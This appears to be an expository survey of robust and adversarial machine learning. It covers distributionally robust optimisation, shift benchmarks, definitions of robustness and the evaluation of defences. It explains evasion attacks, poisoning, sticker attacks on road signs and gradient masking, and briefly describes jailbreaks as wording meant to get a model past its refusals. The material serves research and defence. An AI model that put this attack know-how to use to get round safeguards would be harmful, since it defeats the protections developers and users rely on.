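The training data have the distribution P̂, and the set B(P̂) contains the distributions near it. For each setting θ of the model, an imagined opponent picks the distribution Q in that set with the highest expected loss over examples ξ. The designer then chooses the θ that makes this highest loss as small as possible. If the set contains only P̂, this is the same as ordinary training.

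Suppose 90% of a model's users belong to one group and 10% to another. Model A has a loss of 0.1 on the large group and 0.9 on the small one, so its average loss is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. Model B has losses of 0.2 and 0.4, for an average of 0.22. Ordinary training minimizes average loss and so would lead to A, but someone who cares about the worst-served group would choose B because its worst loss is 0.4 rather than 0.9.

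The choice also depends on how large the set is. If the small group's share is q, A's average loss is 0.1 + 0.8q and B's is 0.2 + 0.2q, which are equal when q is one sixth. A designer who allows for the small group growing to 15% of users will still choose A, but will choose B if the allowance is 20%, and the formula doesn't determine which allowance is reasonable.

There are several ways to define "near". One common approach limits how much the opponent can reweight the training examples, making some count for more and others for less. This protects against a group becoming more common, as in the example. But it can't protect against data from a hospital that supplied none for training, because the opponent can only reweight examples that already exist. Other versions let the opponent change the examples slightly. Blanchet and colleagues show that several standard techniques are forms of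 DRO in a precise sense, so many engineers have used it without knowing. These techniques include ridge regression, which penalises large parameters, and dropout, which disables random parts of a network during training.

### Two opposite treatments of an outlier

Blanchet and colleagues consider DRO and robust statistics "fundamentally different philosophies". The robust statistician assumes that the data are already corrupted and looks for the most favourable explanation of the corruption. For the five readings, this could mean deleting the one whose removal makes the rest fit best, which is the 1000. The mean of the other four is 10. Blanchet and colleagues call this a min-min strategy because the statistician minimises the loss over both the estimate and the possible clean versions of the data.

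Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) is meant for problems in the data that are still to come. An opponent who can reweight the readings will put more weight on the 1000, because it has the largest loss. With squared errors and no limit on the reweighting, the best answer is 504.5, halfway between the smallest reading and the largest. *Generalized Resilience and Robust Statistics* (2019) objects more generally that the worst case in DRO tends to push outlying points further out, which is the opposite of resisting them.

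The gap may be narrower than that. The same 2019 paper shows that DRO does resist outliers if the opponent must choose from a suitable class of well-behaved distributions. In *From Distributional Robustness to Robust Statistics* (2024), Chan, Van Parys and Bennouna studied estimation from corrupted data and found that one kind of DRO set is the smallest that contains the true distribution with a given confidence. Once they assumed a particular family of distributions, as classical statisticians usually do, the set was never larger than one built on Huber's estimator. They conclude that DRO's caution comes from assuming so little about the data.

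So the mathematics can be reconciled, but someone still has to judge whether an odd data point is a mistake or an early sign of the data the model will receive in use. If the small group in the earlier example were mislabelled records, model A would be better.

### Corruption and natural-shift benchmarks

Both approaches need a mathematical description of the possible changes, which is hard to write for fog or a new hospital. Researchers working on image classifiers therefore often use benchmarks, which are shared collections of test data that contain these changes.

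ImageNet-C, which Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich published in 2019, varies picture quality while keeping the object and its label the same. It takes test photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, and adds computer-generated noise, blur, weather effects such as snow and fog, and digital flaws such as heavy compression, each at five strengths.

WILDS, which Pang Wei Koh and colleagues published in 2021, collects datasets in which the shift arose naturally. In some, the data come from new sources. A model might have to find tumours in tissue slides from a hospital that supplied no training data, or identify animals photographed by cameras in new places. In others, the mix of groups changes. In one of these, a model has to recognise toxic comments and is scored on its accuracy for the demographic group where it performs worst, much as in the comparison of models A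 and B.

ImageNet-C lets a tester compare the same photograph with and without fog, so any drop in accuracy is due to the fog. But the fog is simulated, and real fog may look different. WILDS uses data from real hospitals, but these may differ in equipment, procedures and patients at once, which makes a drop in accuracy harder to explain. The cases at a new hospital may also be harder.

Neither kind of picture test covers a change in how the inputs relate to the correct answer. Freiesleben and Grote give the example of a model trained on data from 2020 to predict COVID-19 from symptoms. A dry cough and a lost sense of smell were clear signs of the disease then, but less so with the variants of late 2022. The model would make mistakes on patients from late 2022 even if their records were accurate.

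What counts as a shift also depends on the model's training data. A sketch of a dog is a new kind of input for a model trained on photographs, but perhaps not for CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on captioned images from the web. In *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, researchers at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems split LAION, a web-scale collection of images, into natural images, sketches and ambiguous cases. They used the split to build training sets that lacked one kind of image, and found that much of CLIP's apparent ability to generalise came from similar examples in its training data. A good score on sketches is therefore weak evidence of robustness if nobody has checked the training data for sketches.

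### Is robustness one concept?

Tocchetti, Corti and colleagues (2022), in *A.I. Robustness*, narrowed about 100,000 search results to 560 papers for close analysis and concluded that the notion of robustness is "ill-defined". They found that authors used even "performance" to mean accuracy, running time and sometimes robustness itself. Their own survey also uses "robustness" inconsistently. It defines robustness in general as insensitivity to miscalculated *parameters*, but divides the field into adversarial and natural robustness, which both concern changes to a model's *inputs*.

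Freiesleben and Grote consider three explanations for the confusion. People may want robustness for different purposes, the word may cover things that have nothing in common, or it may be a loose name for something that already has a precise name, such as generalisation. They accept the first and reject the other two. They reject the second mainly because their definition fits all the cases, from shortcuts and bad lighting to attacks and gamed loan models.

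The definition with four blanks does fit them, but it also fits almost anything that can change or stay the same. It makes disagreements easier to state, but it doesn't show that a model that is robust in one sense will be robust in another. In the example with the outlier of 1000, two methods that both count as robust gave answers of 10 and 504.5. Whether resistance to attack carries over to natural shift needs to be tested by experiment.

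Recent usage is close to their view. *Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools* (2026) defines robustness as reliable predictive performance "under specified changes" in the input, and divides it into adversarial and non-adversarial kinds. Huang (2026), in *A Measure-Geometric Theory of Robustness in Machine Learning*, attempts a single geometric account but still describes several phenomena as "linked but non-identical".

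### Robustness and generalisation

A model generalises, in the usual sense, if it makes few errors on new data from the same distribution as its training data. Freiesleben and Grote argue that robustness requires generalisation but also concerns what happens when the distribution changes. Some researchers use the term "out-of-distribution generalisation" instead. Freiesleben and Grote object that this term doesn't specify which distributions count or how large a drop is acceptable, and that it covers only performance. But with those details added, the term would mean nearly the same as their own definition with accuracy as the target, so this part of their argument is mostly about terminology.

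Their claim that robustness requires generalisation is harder to defend. A model that flips a coin to choose between two classes has an expected accuracy of 50% on any data, so it satisfies their formula with a tolerance of zero. They reply, in effect, that analysing the robustness of such a model is pointless, which is true, but their definition doesn't rule the model out.

In *A General Framework for Defining and Optimizing Robustness* (2021), Tibo, Jaeger and Larsen treat robustness and accuracy as separate properties and accept that a classifier that gives the same answer to every input is therefore always maximally robust. A simple result links the two properties. Suppose a model is 95% accurate on ordinary data, a random disturbance leaves the true label unchanged in at least 99% of cases, and the model keeps its answer in 97%. Then its accuracy on disturbed data is at least 95 − 1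 − 3 = 91%. *Robust Processing and Learning* (2026) instead builds both requirements into the definition of robustness. The loss from errors should change only gradually as conditions change, and it should stay below a fixed limit. A coin-flipping model meets the first requirement and should fail the second if the limit is sensible.

In an older line of theory, robustness is what makes generalisation possible. Xu and Mannor (2010), in *Robustness and Generalization*, divide all possible examples into K regions. They call a learning algorithm robust if, whenever a new example falls in the same region as a training example, the model's losses on the two differ by at most ε. With n training examples and a largest possible loss of M, they prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

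$$\big|\text{expected loss} - \text{training loss}\big| \le \epsilon + M\sqrt{\frac{2K\ln 2 + 2\ln(1/\delta)}{n}}$$

They also prove that a weaker form of this property is both necessary and sufficient for generalisation. This doesn't contradict Freiesleben and Grote, because the theorem assumes that new examples come from the same distribution as the training data. It therefore gives no assurance about how a model will perform in fog or at a new hospital.

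The bound can also be very loose. With 100,000 examples, M = 1 and δ = 0.05, the second term is about 0.04 for 100 regions but 0.37 for 10,000, and photographs would need far more regions than that to keep ε small. *Gentle Local Robustness Implies Generalization* (Than et al., 2025) also shows that when classes overlap, bounds of this type can't converge to the true error of even an ideal classifier. The paper offers tighter bounds, two of which are often informative for deep networks trained on ImageNet.

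### A limit on any precise definition

Hornischer (2025), in *Robustness and trustworthiness in AI*, proves that, under four assumptions, no precise notion of robustness can do everything people want from it. The simplest version of the result concerns a model that classifies handwritten digits. The model's answer on an image is robust if it gives the same answer on every realistic image within a fixed distance ε. A long series of realistic images, each less than ε from the last, can connect a clear 1 to a clear 7. The model's answer has to change between two consecutive images in the series, and because those images are within ε of each other, its answer isn't robust on either of them. If an answer is trustworthy only when it is robust on every image for which the model gives it, then only answers that the model gives to every image or to none can be trustworthy.

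This version assumes that such a series of realistic images always exists. The general theorem does without that assumption, and without any particular measure of distance. Apart from some basic rules of logic, it needs only these four principles:

- If a model shows a behaviour robustly on some input, it shows that behaviour there.
- Every trustworthy behaviour is robust.
- If a trustworthy behaviour is absent on some input, then there is an input on which it is robustly absent. A model that can be trusted to recognise a 7 should, for instance, firmly decline to see one in a clear 2.
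- If a behaviour is trustworthy, so is the fact that nobody can trick the model into it by a slight change to the input.

Together they imply that if a model shows a trustworthy behaviour on one input similar to the present one, it shows that behaviour on all such inputs. Trustworthy behaviour then has no boundary between "yes" and "no", which is impossible for most interesting tasks.

Hornischer examines three ways of making robustness precise. The fixed distance ε satisfies all four principles, so the theorem applies to it. Letting ε shrink near a boundary avoids the theorem by giving up the third principle, but the resulting notion is too weak. Suppose a network's score for "stop sign" varies smoothly with the image, and the network answers "yes" above 0.9. An image that scores 0.91 has some neighbourhood in which the score stays above 0.9, even if that neighbourhood is smaller than a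 computer can represent. Every such network would count as robust, however badly trained. The third option is probabilistic. It draws inputs at random, with those closer to the original more likely, and requires the behaviour to appear in more than, say, 70% of them. Hornischer finds this promising but unfinished, and it too has to give up one of the principles to avoid the theorem.

The theorem concerns behaviour that is robust on every input where it occurs, so it doesn't conflict with a model that keeps its answer under attack on 90% of test images. It also doesn't affect tasks whose classes lie well apart, with no realistic images in between. Freiesleben and Grote's tolerance similarly allows failures near a boundary. The theorem is a good reason to distrust a claim that a classifier is robust everywhere, and Hornischer suggests measuring how robust a model is instead of asking whether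 it is robust.

Pichler and Tagliaferri (2026), in *Robust Classification in ML*, keep the version in which ε can shrink, but they change what counts as close. Too many models counted as robust under ordinary distance between pixel values, so they define closeness using the cases that a developer marks as important. A developer might require the model to recognise clear stop signs robustly, but accept mistakes about parking signs or in extremely bad weather. Their logic can then express what a robust answer implies about other properties of the image, for example that anything robustly classified as an 8 contains two clear circles. They rely on an intuitive idea of "slight" difference rather than a numerical threshold, so the developer still has to choose which changes matter.

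## How the two fields overlap and differ

Researchers often treat adversarial machine learning as a branch of robust machine learning, because robust machine learning studies stability under any stated kind of change, and an attack is one kind of change. Tamponi and colleagues report that the literature usually divides robustness into adversarial and natural kinds, and Freiesleben and Grote list adversarial robustness as one of several sub-types.

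Adversarial machine learning fits only partly within robust machine learning. Defending a model against an opponent is largely the same sort of problem as defending it against other changes, but some attacks don't work by disrupting the model's behaviour.

### The shared equation

Vorobeychik writes the problem of learning a model that withstands altered inputs like this:

$$\min_{\theta} \sum_{i} \ \max_{\delta_i:\ c(\delta_i) \le \epsilon} \ \ell(f(x_i+\delta_i;\theta),\, y_i)$$

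The inner part is the evasion attack, which searches for the change δᵢ, no larger than ε, that most increases the loss on each training example. The outer part chooses the model parameters θ that minimise the sum of these worst losses. The equation applies whatever causes the change. If c measures altered pixels, δ could be an attacker's work, and if it measures rotation, δ could come from a tilted camera. Distributionally robust optimisation has the same min-max form, but its imagined opponent picks one distribution for the whole dataset.

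Nobody can solve this exactly for a deep network, because the inner problem is NP-hard. The usual approximation is adversarial training, which repeats three steps:

1. Take a small batch of training examples.
2. Hold θ fixed and attack each example, usually with a few steps of projected gradient descent.
3. Hold the altered examples fixed and adjust θ slightly to lower the loss on them, keeping the original labels.

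The attack has to run again for every batch, because a change that was nearly the worst for the model before an update may be harmless after it. With a ten-step attack, each update therefore takes about eleven gradient computations instead of one. The training is only as good as the attack in step 2, since a weak attack trains the model to withstand only weak changes.

Vorobeychik points out that adversarial training requires no particular assumption about where the changes come from, and that they could even come from a model of how human attackers behave. The changes also need not come from an attacker. For example, *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* (2026) uses "adversarial" for further training on images with common corruptions such as blur.

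Research on natural changes also borrows methods from adversarial research. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) applies worst-case verification, which tries to prove that no allowed change alters the model's answer, to natural changes such as shear (slanting the picture). Out of 100 correctly classified images, the procedure certified 76 against all shears up to a strength of 0.1, but only 4 when the limit was 0.2. It was limited to 20 minutes per image, so some of the uncertified images may also have been safe.

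Tibo and colleagues express both kinds of test in one formula, based on the probability that a model keeps its answer when its input is randomly disturbed. A noise test measures that probability, while an attack test checks only whether it is exactly 1, because an attacker could pick any disturbance that changes the answer.

### Worst-case and random changes

A small example shows how far apart the two tests can be. Take a linear classifier with weights (2, −1, 1) that answers "yes" when its score is positive. For the input (0.3, 0.1, 0.2), the score is

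$$2(0.3) - 1(0.1) + 1(0.2) = 0.7$$

An opponent may move each of the three numbers by up to 0.2. The best attack lowers the first and third and raises the second, which gives (0.1, 0.3, 0) and reduces the score by 0.2 × (2 + 1 + 1) = 0.8, to −0.1. The opponent can do this every time, so the answer always flips.

If a coin toss instead decides whether each number goes up or down by 0.2, there are eight equally likely outcomes. The answer flips in only one of them, when all three tosses go the opponent's way. If just one number with a smaller weight goes the other way, the score is still 0.3. The classifier therefore scores 7/8 on this input in the noise test and zero in the attack test.

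The gap widens as inputs are added. The opponent's changes all push the score the same way, so they shift it by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. Random changes mostly cancel, and the typical shift is ε times the square root of the sum of the *squared* weights. With n weights of equal size w, this comes to

$$\epsilon n w \quad \text{against} \quad \epsilon \sqrt{n}\, w$$

The opponent therefore has a √n-fold advantage, or about 387-fold for the earlier classifier with 150,000 pixel values. Testing such a classifier with random noise alone would make it look much more robust to an opponent than it is.

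*Robustness of classifiers* (2016) proves a similar rule for distances. The random noise needed to change an answer is about √n times as large as the smallest change that would do it. The paper also covers an attacker who can search for the worst change only within a randomly chosen 1% of the possible directions. This attacker needs a change about 10 times as large as the smallest one, which might still be too small to see in a detailed image. So most of the danger remains even when the disturbance is mostly random and the attacker controls only a small part of it.

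### Attacks that upset nothing

The claim that adversarial machine learning is a branch of robust machine learning fits the material covered so far. It fits privacy attacks and model theft less well, because these can succeed even when every answer the model gives is correct.

One could argue that membership inference is also a stability problem. The attack works because adding one person's record changes the trained model, and differential privacy limits that change. In Freiesleben and Grote's scheme, the target would be the trained model and the modifier a single training record. This is a fair reading, but it isn't what people normally mean by a robust model. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), which set up a standard benchmark for adversarial robustness, treats privacy leakage as a separate property and examines how robustness affects it.

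That argument does not apply to model theft. Copying a model through its public interface does not change the model or its behaviour, and a perfectly stable model would be no harder to copy.

European law separates the two topics less clearly. According to *Towards Assuring EU AI Act Compliance and Adversarial Robustness of LLMs* (2024), Article 15 of the AI Act places errors, faults and inconsistencies under robustness, and adversarial and poisoning attacks under cybersecurity. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), however, uses "robustness" for a system's ability to keep working as intended when people try to get around its safeguards. It adds that Article 15 concerns how systems behave under interference, not theft or copying of the model.

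Much of robust machine learning involves no opponent. *Measuring Deep Learning Performance* (2026) even uses the word "robustness" when the data stay the same. It trains each model 100 times with different random seeds, the numbers that fix the chance elements of training, and measures robustness by the spread of the results. Such work shows that the two fields aren't identical, but not that adversarial machine learning is more than a branch of robust machine learning. Theft is better evidence for that, because it belongs to adversarial machine learning alone. Evasion and most poisoning belong to both fields.

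### Hard cases

For many borderline cases, it helps to ask whether the change would have been different with a different model. Freiesleben and Grote similarly ask whether the environment adapts strategically to the model and harms its performance.

Fog on a road sign is the same whatever software the car runs, so it is a matter for robust machine learning only. A sticker could be either. Montasser (2023), in *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning*, mentions small stickers that researchers attached to traffic signs to fool self-driving cars. They designed those stickers to cause errors, which makes this an attack. A band's sticker that happened to cause the same misreading would be a natural change. The car has to read the sign in both cases, but the risk estimates differ. An engineer can count the ordinary stickers in a city, whereas an attacker would put one where it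 does most damage. (There may not be many such attackers. Carlini and colleagues remark in a footnote that they may have little financial reason to harm self-driving cars.)

Mislabelled data and poisoned data differ in how the errors arose. The two datasets could be identical, so nobody can tell which is which from the data alone. A tired worker who confuses wolves with huskies would make the same mistakes whatever model was trained on the data, whereas a poisoner chooses which labels to change by working out what the model will learn from them.

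Some people falsify data without wanting the model to fail. Vorobeychik describes a line of work called strategic regression, in which each person supplies one data point and wants the result to be accurate for that point. Suppose three people report 9, 10 and 12, and the estimate is the mean, about 10.3. The first person can report 5 instead and pull the mean down to exactly 9. If the estimate is the median, it stays at 10 despite the same lie. More generally, fitting a line by minimizing absolute rather than squared errors prevents any group from gaining by lying together. Statisticians already used the median to guard against recording errors, and it also guards against this kind of lying.

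A change in spammers' behavior is an attack if they are reacting to the filter, for example by starting to misspell the words it blocks. If they switch from selling pills to selling cryptocurrency because the market has moved, that is ordinary distribution shift. A mail provider could check whether spammers are reacting by running different filters on two random groups of mailboxes. If the spam sent to one group starts to differ from the spam sent to the other, the spammers are responding to the filters.

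College admissions, the usual example of strategic classification, are a harder case because applicants react to the formula much as an attacker would. Each looks for a change δ, within the budget ε, that produces the answer "admit". Vorobeychik isn't convinced by the objection that applicants, unlike attackers, aren't trying to maximise the model's errors, because maximising error is only a stand-in for what real attackers want, and adversarial training works with other goals too.

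He does find differences elsewhere. If a college has only k places, the benefit of a higher score depends on what other applicants do, so applicants must respond to each other as well as to the formula. The college can also ask which rules would give applicants no reason to misreport, or how to use a limited number of audits, questions that make little sense for malware.

We also need to ask whether the change alters the right answer. Researchers who study adversarial examples assume that it doesn't; for example, a doctored picture of a stop sign still shows a stop sign. Paying for tips on guessing fits the equation for evasion, because it raises an applicant's score without making them a better student. But an applicant who responds to the formula by spending the year learning mathematics deserves the higher score, so a college would be making a mistake if it made its formula "robust" to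 this. Freiesleben and Grote note that it is difficult to prevent gaming while encouraging real improvement, partly because doing so requires knowing which features *cause* success.

The equation alone isn't enough to decide such cases. Vorobeychik observes that algorithmic recourse, which tells rejected people the smallest change that would get them accepted, solves essentially the same problem as an attacker. The advice "raise your test score by 20 points" could come from a helpful admissions office or from someone probing the formula for weaknesses.

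A jailbreak belongs to both fields because the developer wants the model to keep refusing certain requests however the user words them, and the user is looking for wording that makes it stop refusing. If a user gets forbidden content by accident, with an innocently phrased question, that is only a robustness failure, because the user was not trying to get past the refusal.

### Does one kind of robustness bring the other?

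Adversarial robustness doesn't seem to be just a stricter version of general robustness. The evidence that training a model against attacks also helps it handle other changes, such as bad weather or new cameras, is good for some changes and poor for most others.

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, make the best case for a link. For a linear model, they show that the error rate under random noise fixes the distance d to the nearest error:

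$$d = -\sigma\, \Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise on each input, μ is the error rate under that noise, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the bell curve. If σ is 0.1 and the model gets 1% of noisy copies wrong, then d is about 0.23. In a small colour picture with 3,072 pixel values, a typical noisy copy is 5.54 away from the original, so the nearest error is more than 20 times closer.

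Neural networks aren't linear, but Ford and colleagues found that this relation held approximately for most of the images they tested. They conclude that adversarial examples are no closer to the original images than we should expect, given how often the models misclassify noisy images. Moving the nearest error further away generally requires reducing the errors in noise as well.

They then tested models on 15 kinds of corruption, using CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Adversarial training improved the overall result and was especially good against blur, but it did much worse than ordinary training on fog and contrast. On the most severe change in contrast, the adversarially trained model was 55.3% accurate and the ordinary one 85.7%.

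*Linking average- and worst-case perturbation robustness via class selectivity and dimensionality* (2020) gives a possible reason in its summary of earlier work. Attacks on ordinary models tend to alter fine detail, and adversarial training makes models rely on that detail less, which should help when noise or blur spoils it. Fog mostly changes the broad pattern of light and dark, so a model that depends more on that pattern could easily do worse.

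Noise, blur and simulated fog are changes a computer makes to existing pictures. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions to see whether resistance to such changes predicts how well models do on new, unaltered photographs.

They first had to separate robustness from plain accuracy. Suppose one model falls from 80% to 75% on the new photographs, and another from 90% to 76%. The second is still more accurate on them, though it has lost much more. Taori and colleagues therefore measured *effective robustness*:

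$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_2(f) - \beta(\text{acc}_1(f))$$

Here acc₁ is accuracy on the standard test, acc₂ is accuracy on the shifted test, and β gives the shifted accuracy that ordinary models with the same acc₁ usually reach. A model with ρ = 0 is no more robust than is typical of ordinary models with the same standard accuracy.

One of the shifted tests was ImageNetV2, a new set of photographs collected to replicate the original ImageNet test set. Across the models, effective robustness on ImageNetV2 had a correlation of −0.05 with resistance to attacks, which is practically none, and 0.24 with resistance to corruptions. Training on much more data was the only method that helped with several natural shifts, and the gains were small and unreliable.

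There were two exceptions. One was video, where the test scored each model on whichever of several neighbouring frames it handled worst. Adversarially trained models had an average effective robustness of 6.7 percentage points on one video dataset and 4.9 on the other. This isn't very surprising, because the test itself measures performance on the worst of many small changes. But the models had lost so much ordinary accuracy that they still did worse on those frames than models of the same design without adversarial training, by an average of 8.5 and 0.7 points respectively.

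The other exception was ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, sculptures and other renditions of objects. One adversarially trained model had an effective robustness of 22.7 points on it and was also 5.7 points more accurate than its ordinary counterpart. Adversarial training can therefore improve accuracy under a large natural shift.

In *Beyond Accuracy*, a larger study than Taori's with consistent results, Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (2025) compared 326 image classifiers and found no statistically significant correlation between resistance to attacks and resistance to either corruptions or new kinds of image. Some earlier studies had reported a link, but Hesse and colleagues note that earlier work used fewer and older models, so whether a link appears may depend on which models one compares.

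They also compared 11 adversarially trained models with their ordinary counterparts, which is better evidence about the training itself. Their robustness scores are shares of a model's ordinary accuracy:

| Average score | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary accuracy | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Under attack | 0.12 | 0.52 |
| Under corruptions | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| On new kinds of image | 0.60 | 0.63 |

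Hesse and colleagues count the last row as an improvement, but the difference isn't statistically significant. It also disappears when we multiply each score by ordinary accuracy. The ordinary models get roughly 49% of the new images right (0.60 × 0.82) and the adversarially trained ones 47%, so there is no reason to prefer them for sketches and paintings.

Other comparisons in the study show the two kinds of robustness moving in opposite directions. Models that learn from images and text together scored 1.00 on new kinds of image, against 0.56 for standard models with the same design, but under attack they scored 0.10 against 0.18. (Some of the gain probably comes from similar images in their training data.)

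Theory may explain part of this mixture. Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, study misleading cues. In a well-known dataset of bird photographs, for example, most water birds appear in front of water, so a model can learn the background instead of the bird. Earlier work had found that adversarial training can make models rely more on such cues. Wang and colleagues replaced the full training procedure with one simple enough to analyse. They fit a linear classifier, attacked its training data once, and fit a second classifier to the altered data.

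The outcome depends on how strongly the cue goes with the label and on which of the two features is easier to recognise. When the cue is only moderately reliable, attacks that change every input by up to a fixed amount tend to *reduce* the second classifier's dependence on it. When the cue is almost always right, they help only if the bird itself is easy to recognise. A plausible reason is that a fixed amount of tampering destroys more of a faint signal than of a clear one, so the model relies more on whichever feature is clearer. The experiments used artificial data that matched the theory's assumptions, so they don't establish what will happen with real photographs.

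*Deepfake detectors are DUMB* (2026) tested five detectors on two collections of faked videos. Adversarial training helped little when a detector trained on one collection had to work on the other, and in some badly mismatched cases it made the detector easier to fool.

Ford and colleagues asked developers of defences to report results under distribution shift as well as under attack, and some now do. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) tests its method on corrupted images and newly collected images, with and without an attack. The method lost a smaller share of its accuracy than full adversarial training on three of five benchmarks. Both methods are forms of adversarial training, so the comparison doesn't show whether either beats ordinary training on foggy images.

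On this evidence, training against small attacks helps with changes that resemble them, such as noise, blur and the shift from one video frame to the next. The developer has to test the model separately on any other kind of change.

### Three reasons to attack a model

Carlini and colleagues give three common motives for studying defences against adversarial examples. The first is security, since somebody may attack the system. The second is to find the worst case in conditions nobody controls, because a deliberate search can find failures too rare for random testing to reveal. The third is to measure how far machines still are from human abilities. A model can outperform people on ordinary photographs but do no better than guessing after changes that wouldn't trouble a person.

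The motive for a test affects how much access the attacker should get. To protect a spam filter from outsiders who can't see inside it, the tester should give the attacker only the access those outsiders have. To find the worst case for a car's vision system, the tester has no reason to limit the attacker's access. Both tests need a precise threat model.

The motive for searching for adversarial examples also affects whether to search at all. *Landscape of AI safety concerns* (2024), which works through the safety argument for a track detector, divides lack of robustness into attacks and natural variation. It lets developers leave out attacks if they can convince experts that attacks aren't relevant to the detector's use. That is reasonable if security is the only concern. But *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023) treats adversarial examples as signs of weaknesses that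 also matter outside attacks, and on that view developers should search for them even if an attack is unlikely. The second view seems safer for a system that could kill someone, provided the search covers changes that could happen on a real track.

Comparisons between models and people have given mixed results. *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness* (2025) scored models on many benchmarks of how closely they resemble human brains and behaviour, and found that the average score was only weakly related to accuracy under attack. Some benchmarks were much more strongly related to it, and many of the strongest concerned how much a model relies on texture. This fits the 11 pairs of models that Hesse and colleagues compared. People mostly recognise objects by shape, and adversarial training raised the share of the models' decisions based on shape rather than texture from 0.29 to 0.72. A security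 team could use the same 11 pairs to judge a defence, an engineer to see how much the defence worsens performance in bad weather, and a psychologist to study how machines see.

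## What counts as evidence of robustness

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) points out that an attacker has to find only one input that works, while a defender has to rule out all of them. This asymmetry helps explain why so many published defences later turned out not to work. One successful attack within the threat model refutes a defence, but a failed attack doesn't establish robustness, since it may have failed because the search was too short or the code had a bug.

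We can write this as an inequality. Suppose an attack A turns each test image xᵢ, with true label yᵢ, into an altered image A(xᵢ). Over n test images,

$$\underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[f(x_i+\delta)=y_i \text{ for every permitted } \delta\big]}_{\text{true robust accuracy}} \ \le\ \underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[f(A(x_i))=y_i\big]}_{\text{measured robust accuracy}}$$

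where **1**[…] is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The right-hand side checks one change per image and the left-hand side checks all of them, so the measured figure can be too high but never too low. If one attack leaves a model with 60% accuracy, a better one may leave it with 55% or with nothing, and the first result doesn't tell us which.

Tests of natural shift don't have this problem. If a model correctly reads 800 of 1,000 randomly chosen X-rays from a new hospital, its accuracy there is about 80%, give or take 2.5 percentage points at 95% confidence. The X-rays don't change in response to the model, so a second sample from the same hospital should give nearly the same result. But the figure is an estimate for that hospital only, and the usual mistake with a shift benchmark is to apply its score to places it didn't cover. A score under attack can be badly wrong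 even for the images in the test.

### Gradient masking

Attacks often fail because of gradient masking, which means that the defence deprives the attacker of a useful gradient without removing the model's errors.

The small linear classifier from earlier has weights (2, −1, 1) and gives the input (0.3, 0.1, 0.2) a score of 0.7. An opponent who may move each number by up to 0.2 can lower the score to −0.1 and flip the answer. A "defence" that rounds each number to the nearest tenth before scoring makes the score flat almost everywhere, so its gradient there is zero. Projected gradient descent then stays where it started, and the tester records a failed attack. But the bad input (0.1, 0.3, 0) is still within the bound, and rounding doesn't change it, so the answer still flips. An attacker could find it by trying random combinations, or by ignoring the rounding when computing the gradient.

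Athalye and colleagues describe three ways in which a defence can do this. It can include a step with no usable gradient, like the rounding. It can add randomness, so that one gradient computation says little about the next. Or it can pass the input through such a long chain of computations that the gradient shrinks to nothing or grows out of control. Some designers did this without meaning to. The paper lists warning signs that a tester can check for:

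- An attack that takes one step does better than one that takes many.
- An attacker who sees only the outputs does better than one who knows everything about the model.
- Random guessing within the bound finds errors that the gradient attack missed.
- Raising the bound doesn't raise the attack's success rate.
- The attack still fails on some images when there is no bound at all. With no limit, the attacker could replace the picture with a different one, so success should reach 100%.

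The rounding defence shows the third sign, since tossing a coin for each number finds the error one time in eight, while the gradient attack never finds it.

The researchers then examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference, that claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven relied on masked gradients. New attacks, each within the original paper's threat model, reduced the accuracy of six of these to between 0% and 9%. The seventh kept 55% accuracy, but Athalye and colleagues report that the principle behind it gives no protection and that imperfections in the implementation had obstructed their best attack. The other two defences were forms of adversarial training. One kept 47% accuracy on small colour photographs, and the new tests did not contradict its developers' claims.

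### Adaptive attacks

An adaptive attack is designed for the particular defence under test. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report that hardly any papers on defences included one in 2017, about a third did by 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. They tested thirteen defences from three leading conferences to see whether the better testing had produced better defences. All thirteen lost a substantial part of their claimed accuracy, and most were no more robust than an undefended or ordinary baseline model.

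This wasn't a random sample, because the researchers chose defences that illustrated different ideas. But they fixed the list in advance and reported every result, and in all but one case the defence's developers agreed that the attacks worked. (The others didn't reply to the first message.)

The new attacks needed no new techniques and were simpler than the ones in the original papers. Many developers had reused an attack that beat an earlier defence without adapting it to their own. Others had set the attack to optimise the wrong quantity, so even optimising it perfectly might not have fooled the model. One of the thirteen defences, k-Winners Take All, masked its gradients on purpose, two years after Athalye's warning. Several developers had added adversarial training to their method and claimed the combination was stronger than either part. Tramèr and colleagues found that many such combinations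 were less robust than adversarial training alone, presumably because the developers had trained them against an attack that was too weak.

A tester can also run a standard attack badly, for instance with steps that are too large. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack to prevent this. AutoAttack runs four attacks, two of them improved versions of projected gradient descent, and has no settings for the tester to choose. A model counts as robust on an image only if all four attacks fail. Croce and Hein tested more than 50 models from recent papers and found lower accuracy than the papers had reported in all but one case, often by more than 10%.

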